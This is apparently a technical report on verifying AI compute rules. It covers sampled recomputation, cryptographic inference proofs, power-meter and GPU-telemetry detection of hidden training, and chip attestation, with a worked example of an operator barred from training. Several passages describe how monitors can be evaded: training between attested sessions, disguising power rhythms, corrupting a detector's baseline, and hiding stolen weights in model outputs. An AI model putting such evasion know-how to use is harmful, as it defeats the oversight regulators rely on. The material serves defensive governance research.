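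WarpGuard also leaves out attacks that inject new code into GPU memory, although Guo and colleagues had shown that such attacks work. A hijacked kernel might erase WarpGuard's records, because they stay in ordinary GPU memory until the host collects them. The prototype collects the CPU's path but doesn't check it, and nobody has reported testing the prototype on a data-center cluster.

### Recomputing a random sample

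A verifier that recalculates a result doesn't need to trust the machine that produced it. Repeating all the work would cost as much as doing it the first time, so the verifier checks a sample:

1. The operator records the inputs, weights and outputs of every step and sends the verifier a hash of the records. This commits the operator to them.
2. The verifier picks steps at random.
3. The operator reveals the records for those steps, and the verifier checks them against the hash.
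4. The verifier recomputes the steps on hardware it trusts and compares the results.

The order matters because an operator that knew the sample in advance could do only those steps honestly.

If a fraction f of the recorded steps is false and the verifier checks k random steps, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the steps are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. This is true whether the operator recorded a hundred thousand steps or a hundred million. But if only 0.1% of the steps are false, 300 checks find one just 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

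Training is harder to sample than inference because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the operator saves a checkpoint every few steps. Each checkpoint contains the weights and everything else that affects the next step, such as the running averages used to update the weights, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. To check step 38, an auditor restores the checkpoint from step 35 and repeats three steps.

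They tested this on LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In a 100-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model, they planted two false records and one skipped update. The auditor picked ten random steps and caught one of the false records. At step 35, the operator had reported a weight update of size zero, but the auditor calculated 0.085. By then the auditor had repeated 34 steps, some of them more than once, in 145 seconds. The training took 363 seconds, so checking such a short run saves less time than the sample size suggests.

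Xia and colleagues also tried checking suspicious-looking steps more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the operator had altered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. It increased audit time by 38% when the operator had skipped updates, because those steps didn't look unusual. The researchers knew where the cheating was and used that to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

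### When honest results don't match

Two correct runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results, so a mismatch doesn't always mean cheating. Computers round after each operation, which makes the order of additions matter. On a computer that keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because both additions round back down. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip and the software. An auditor who repeats a correct computation on a CPU may therefore get different bits, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out.

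In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), which changes everything the model writes afterwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the model over the operator's actual response. The verifier can process the whole response at once, typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. It then uses the original random seed to work out which token the model should have picked at each position. Rounding differences should matter only where two tokens were nearly tied.

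Rinberg and colleagues wanted to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, their check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate was below 1%. They also describe Token-DiFR, a closely related method that can detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider has compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

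Some other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal values. A provider could get around these by writing any text it likes, running the model over it afterwards and submitting matching fingerprints. A verifier can address this by checking the choice of tokens against a fixed seed, but it then needs the weights, the prompt and the seed. An operator with a secret model would therefore have to let someone it trusts do the checking.

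A verifier can't check training by repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting weights produce different models that are equally valid. Short stretches from a committed starting point are repeatable, apart from rounding. A verifier can allow for rounding by accepting small differences, but in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the differences grew as the recomputed stretches got longer. A cheater could also exploit the tolerance by making many small changes that each fall within the limit but can add up.

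The alternative is to make the results match exactly. Xia and colleagues forced the GPU to calculate in a fixed way and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4–49.9%, depending on the length of the training texts. The auditor also needed the same type of GPU and the same software.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for matching hardware. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100s so that anyone can repeat any step on another Nvidia GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple chip and get the same bits. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard optimized software, depending on the number of machines.

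Even with exact matching, random checks are likely to miss rare cheating. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. If someone had tampered with three of the roughly 85,000 steps in their training run, 300 random checks would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one. The researchers therefore suggest that many volunteers check different steps until they have covered them all, which would mean repeating the entire run.

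### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a response without repeating the computation. The operator commits to the model's weights and attaches a proof to each response. Producing a valid proof should be practically impossible unless the response follows from those weights and the prompt.

Such proofs work because a random test can take far less computation than the calculation it checks. Suppose an operator claims to have multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The verifier can pick a random column of numbers, multiply it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed product times the same column. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results almost always differ. The test needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than the full matrix multiplication.

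Producing the proof is the slow part, although it has quickly become faster. In late 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Anyone can check the 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds on one CPU core.

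Sable proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. The modified model's top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so the operator has to serve the modified version to its users. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could expose a secret model.

Anthropic's FlashProve produces proofs that keep the weights hidden. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with "AI pacing requirements". According to Solberg, FlashProve can process about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token. *FlashProve-Next* puts the proving time at 71–93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

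*FlashProve-Next* lets the operator keep its normal software and proves only random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues describe it as proving properties of the finished model, which falls far short of proving every training step.

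*FlashProve-Next* proves that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but even a perfect proof doesn't identify which GPU did the work. An operator could produce all its proofs on one group of machines while another group did something else.

### Work the operator never declared

Recomputation and proofs can only test work that the operator reports. Suppose an operator uses 600 GPUs to serve customers and 400 to train a model in secret. It submits accurate records for the 600, and all 300 of the verifier's random checks pass because f in the sampling formula is the fraction of *records* that are false, which here is zero.

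To rule out undeclared work, the verifier has to account for everything the GPUs did. All computation uses electricity, so the verifier can start with a power meter that the operator doesn't control. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss on Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Energy measurements can miss hidden work because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could plausibly use anywhere from 70 to 100 units of energy, the operator can do it with 70 and use the other 30 for hidden work. The meter then reads 100, which is within the range expected for the declared work alone.

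In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. This upper limit is cautious because it combines the conditions most favorable to the cheater, which may not all be possible at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity.

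The limit fell to 0.059 when Kimpson and colleagues applied their tightest restrictions and assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions. For 1,000 GPUs, that still equals the full capacity of 59 GPUs. Recomputation and power measurement are more useful together, because rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it should have used. Neither method helps with a data center the verifier doesn't know about.

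### Telling training from inference

Unexplained power use is evidence of extra work, and its pattern might show what that work was. When many GPUs train a model together, they repeatedly compute, exchange results and update the weights, often about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times.

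Network records could show the exchange of results more directly. If an operator declares that two groups of servers do unrelated work, heavy traffic between them at every training step would suggest otherwise. But traffic on NVLink inside a server wouldn't appear in records of the network between servers. Published accuracy figures mostly concern power and the GPU's own readings:

- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labeled recordings of readings from the GPU itself.
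- Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on an H200's power supply, because an operator can falsify the GPU's own readings.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on an H200, but taught the detector only what the declared work looks like. It flags everything else.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data center and searched its readings for the rhythm of training.

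| Source of the readings | Training in the open | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | As low as 43% detected |
| Current probe, learning from examples of training | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise |
| Current probe, learning only declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected |
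| Simulated data-center meter | At least 96% detected | As low as 27% of five-minute windows detected |

According to Kimpson, LoRA fine-tuning diluted with other work was the hardest disguise for the two classifiers that learned from examples of training. In Gargiulo's study, adding a second test for the moment when training updates the weights raised detection to at least 98%. Kimpson's own experiment didn't include this disguise.

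Kimpson's detector also caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so the detector also flags work that has nothing to do with AI.

This method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could do the same by slipping just 90 seconds of training into the recording. The verifier should therefore supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with disguised training. Testing with ordinary training isn't enough,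 because the corrupted detector still caught it.

The data-center study used a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day. Watching for longer works better. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. That disguise varies the amount of work in each training step, and in small experiments it increased the computation needed to train a model equally well by 93–267%. The detection results come from simulated power readings, and a real operator might have a battery large enough to smooth out the rhythm in its power draw.

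*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers could also become less reliable if training and inference grow more alike. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on responses that the model itself generates, so a classifier could correctly label much of a training run as inference.

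## Working through a rule that permits inference and forbids training

Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, and a rule lets it serve one approved model on them but forbids it to train any model. A verifier has to judge whether the operator followed the rule for 30 days. Several governance proposals would require similar judgements.

### What governance proposals expect from accelerators

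*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an agreement that limits the total computation in a training run. A verifier would locate the AI chips, rule out sites that couldn't support a large run, and check that the remaining sites aren't conducting one. Chips that attest to their own location would help the verifier find them without site visits. A complete ban on training is harder to check than a limit. Fine-tuning may need only one server, so the verifier can't rule out small sites.

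*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would have new security hardware to certify how much computation and data a training run used, how many parameters the model had, and perhaps how much reinforcement learning followed. To check the inference-only rule, a verifier would need such certificates for all or nearly all of a data center's significant workloads.

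*Beyond Training* proposes using enclaves already on the market to prove which model produced an output, and estimates that AI companies could meet such a requirement within two to three years by adapting existing services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* spreads verification over six layers, so an agreement wouldn't depend on the chips alone.

The United States is closer to a legal requirement, but only for tracking chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of this anti-smuggling bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that can verify whether someone has "illegally diverted" exported AI chips to forbidden destinations. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and one option is a periodic on-site audit, which needs no evidence from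 the chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

The toughest option would have GPUs signal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

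On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach them. As of December 4, the Act was not law. If it passes, it will help show where chips are, but it won't provide evidence about what they compute.

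### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that attests GPUs. It monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use the service. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same report cites an estimate by CSET, a research center, that the service can locate a GPU to within about 20 miles at best, which may be enough to identify the country but not the building.

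The operator installs a program on its own host that sends readings such as power use and utilization to Nvidia. The program also collects a GPU's signed measurements, daily or on demand, and sends them to Nvidia's remote attestation service for checking. Nvidia writes that these checks ensure every GPU's configuration is "untampered with and up to date." That claim is too strong, because a new signature doesn't show that the GPU measured its firmware again.

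NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide adds that the attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems not in confidential mode. An operator that turns on GPU confidential computing therefore has to arrange its own attestation.

### How much training fits into 5% of the time

A server with eight GPUs provides 5,760 GPU-hours over 30 days. If the operator secretly uses 5% of that time for training, it gets 288 GPU-hours, equivalent to using the whole server for 36 hours.

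Yin and Wang measured about 1.57 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one B300 in confidential mode, multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Real training also involves slower steps, so assume it achieves 40% of that speed:

288 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.57 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, one server could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15 billion tokens, which is ample for most fine-tuning.

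Across 10,000 servers, the total is about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer has extra duties. If all the hidden time went into one model, its training would reach 65% of that threshold in a month and pass it after about 46 days.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also sets a threshold, requiring a license for overseas data centers that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to Chinese-headquartered companies. Those points measure chip capacity, so they can't be compared with a number of training operations.

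The operator could use 5% of its server time for training in two ways. It could train on every server for 72 minutes a night, or set aside 500 servers and train on them all month. The verifier needs different evidence to catch each scheme.

### With a boot report from every GPU

Suppose the verifier sends its own nonce to all 80,000 GPUs and receives 80,000 valid reports with different identities. It can conclude that the operator has access to that many genuine Nvidia GPUs, and that each loaded approved firmware when it last started. The reports give the verifier a useful inventory of chips to account for.

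The reports don't show whether the operator followed the rule. The operator could break it just by starting a training program, which requires no exploit or special equipment, and every report would still be valid under both schemes.

The verifier has to trust Nvidia for the inventory and the operator for any statement about training. Fleet Intelligence would add readings that might reveal training, but the program that collects them runs on the operator's host, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

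### With an enclave on the host as well

Now suppose the GPUs work with confidential virtual machines, and the verifier has evidence linking each virtual machine to its GPUs. Intel describes attesting the CPU and GPU together as more secure than attesting the GPU alone.

The verifier can now conclude that a known system image started in a genuine enclave and received control of these GPUs. If the measured image includes the driver, the verifier can also conclude that the driver was the expected one. But an ordinary image with PyTorch can serve or train a model, so the operator can run the same training program inside the enclave, again without exploiting a flaw.

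The verifier now trusts the CPU maker and the software that links the two devices, as well as Nvidia. This provides little additional evidence about training, and the enclave may make other checks harder. A cloud company that rents servers to the operator can no longer see what the virtual machine is running, and neither can an inspector with access to the host.

### With a measured workload and verified custody

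The next improvement is to measure the whole serving system, including its start-up command and the approved weights. The verifier, or a reviewer it trusts, checks the source code to confirm that the system accepts only text, cannot update its weights and refuses unmeasured code. An independent custodian also guards the servers, because an operator with physical access could steal an Intel signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack.

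Such a system is harder to build on AMD hosts than on Intel ones. Rezabek and colleagues point out that AMD SEV-SNP, unlike Intel TDX, currently measures only the launch. On an AMD host, the image measured at launch therefore has to contain the hashes of everything that loads later and check each component against them.

With this evidence, the verifier can conclude that approved inference software controlled the GPUs during the attested sessions, unless someone hijacked that software or broke the enclave. This is the first conclusion that bears directly on the rule.

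The easiest way around the rule is probably to train between sessions. If the verifier accepts 95% availability because servers need maintenance, each server can be offline for 36 hours a month, the same as in the example. Each night, the operator could shut down the approved virtual machine, start another that trains for an hour or so, and then restore the approved one. The reports from before and after the training would both be valid. Switching can be quick. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode in 287 seconds with the default software and in 8.4 seconds with an improved loader.

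The verifier can make this harder by counting the time that no attested session covers and asking the custodian to record every restart. Even a 99% availability requirement leaves 7.2 uncovered hours per server, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations across the fleet. A custodian could close this gap by allowing only the approved image to start, if it also controls the management controllers and the hosts' firmware.

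The operator would then need to attack the measured software or its enclave. A hypervisor attack such as Mior could work, but only until the verifier required the fix. The operator couldn't simply set aside 500 of its servers for training, because they wouldn't produce the required reports, but it could train on servers that the verifier doesn't know about.

The verifier now depends on Nvidia, the CPU maker, the people who reviewed and built the software, and the custodian.

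The operator could also use the approved model to write training examples for another model, or to score that model's answers, and do the weight updates elsewhere. All the work on the declared servers would be inference, so no measurement can solve this problem. The rule itself has to specify whether this is allowed.

### With recomputation and outside monitoring as well

Finally, suppose the verifier recomputes a random sample of the model's responses on hardware it trusts, installs its own power meters, and monitors the network between servers.

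Recomputation tests only the recorded responses, so the power meters and network monitors have to reveal any other work. The 500 servers that train all month would have to exchange updates constantly, which should show up in the network traffic. If the operator trains on all its servers at night, their power use should rise and fall together when few customers are making requests.

The verifier can conclude that the sampled responses were correct, up to a stated error rate, and that its instruments detected no sign of training at the declared sites. It can't conclude that no training took place. Total energy use alone may not reveal a 5% diversion, since the tightest limit that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for the older A100 was 5.9% of capacity. The verifier would have to rely on the pattern of power use, which an operator can disguise, though doing so has drawbacks.

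The operator's simplest option may now be to train somewhere else. Using 5% of 80,000 GPUs equals running 4,000 GPUs full time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and predicts that companies will hide their training this way if an agreement bans it. Chip tracking would help because it could reveal GPUs missing from the operator's declared sites. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, so it wouldn't help a verifier find undeclared GPUs inside the United States.

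The verifier also has to trust whoever installs and maintains the meters, and the hardware that repeats the computations. But the verifier depends less on the chip makers, since a power meter works without Nvidia's or Intel's signature. If the operator is under suspicion, the verifier would probably learn more about training from custody, recomputation and monitoring than from a GPU report and a host enclave. Enclaves would still be useful for recomputing responses without exposing customers' prompts or the model's weights.

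### If the operator is cooperative

The same evidence supports stronger conclusions when the operator wants to follow the rule and worries about intruders. A cooperative operator has no reason to hide a restart or to train during maintenance. Its own guards can serve as custodians, and its logs are useful unless an intruder has altered them. The operator would also notice if 500 servers stopped handling customer requests.

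The table shows what a remote intruder would need in order to train on the GPUs without the evidence revealing it.

| Evidence | What the intruder needs |
|---|---|
| GPU boot reports | Access to the host, with no change to the GPU's firmware |
| Host enclave added | Access to the confidential virtual machine, or a working attack on the enclave |
| Measured workload and custody added | A way to hijack the measured software or break the enclave, usable again after each restart |
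| Recomputation and monitoring added | The same attack, plus a way to make the training look like normal work |

For this operator, even the boot reports help, and the host enclave is a large improvement because taking over the host is no longer enough. Once the operator measures the workload too, the verifier can reasonably accept that the servers did only inference, if the software is up to date and the logs have no unexplained gaps. Recomputing a small sample of responses is still worthwhile because it could catch a mistake, such as loading the wrong model version.

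The verifier now has to trust the operator to be honest and competent, which includes keeping its logs safe from the intruder. If the operator stops cooperating, the conclusion no longer holds, even though every report would look the same.

### Whether partial evidence is useful

Partial evidence can be worth using because it makes cheating harder. One employee can break the rule by starting a training program if boot reports are the only evidence. With measured workloads and an independent custodian, the operator needs a hidden data center, a supply of working exploits or the custodian's help. Each takes more people and money and leaves more for a whistleblower or inspector to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that companies could start by voluntarily verifying particular claims, and that a formal agreement could grow out of this.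 Waiting for complete evidence would rule out this gradual approach.

People may treat a valid report as proof that the operator obeyed the rule. A dashboard showing that 80,000 GPUs have passed their integrity checks looks like evidence of compliance, even if half of them are training. Technical descriptions can encourage the same mistake. *Beyond Training* defines its enclave method as attesting "the integrity of the computation it performs," but a launch measurement can't establish that if an attacker hijacks the program later. A government that made this mistake might cancel the inspections that would have caught the operator. By contrast, Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person for smuggling after it requires Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin.

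Partial evidence seems worth collecting as long as the verifier reports exactly what it covers. In this example, a better summary of the month than "compliant" would be "Approved inference software controlled all 80,000 declared GPUs for 98.5% of the month. We have no evidence for the other 10.8 hours per server, or for any undeclared GPUs." A regulator can then work out how much training would fit into the missing hours and decide whether to send an inspector.
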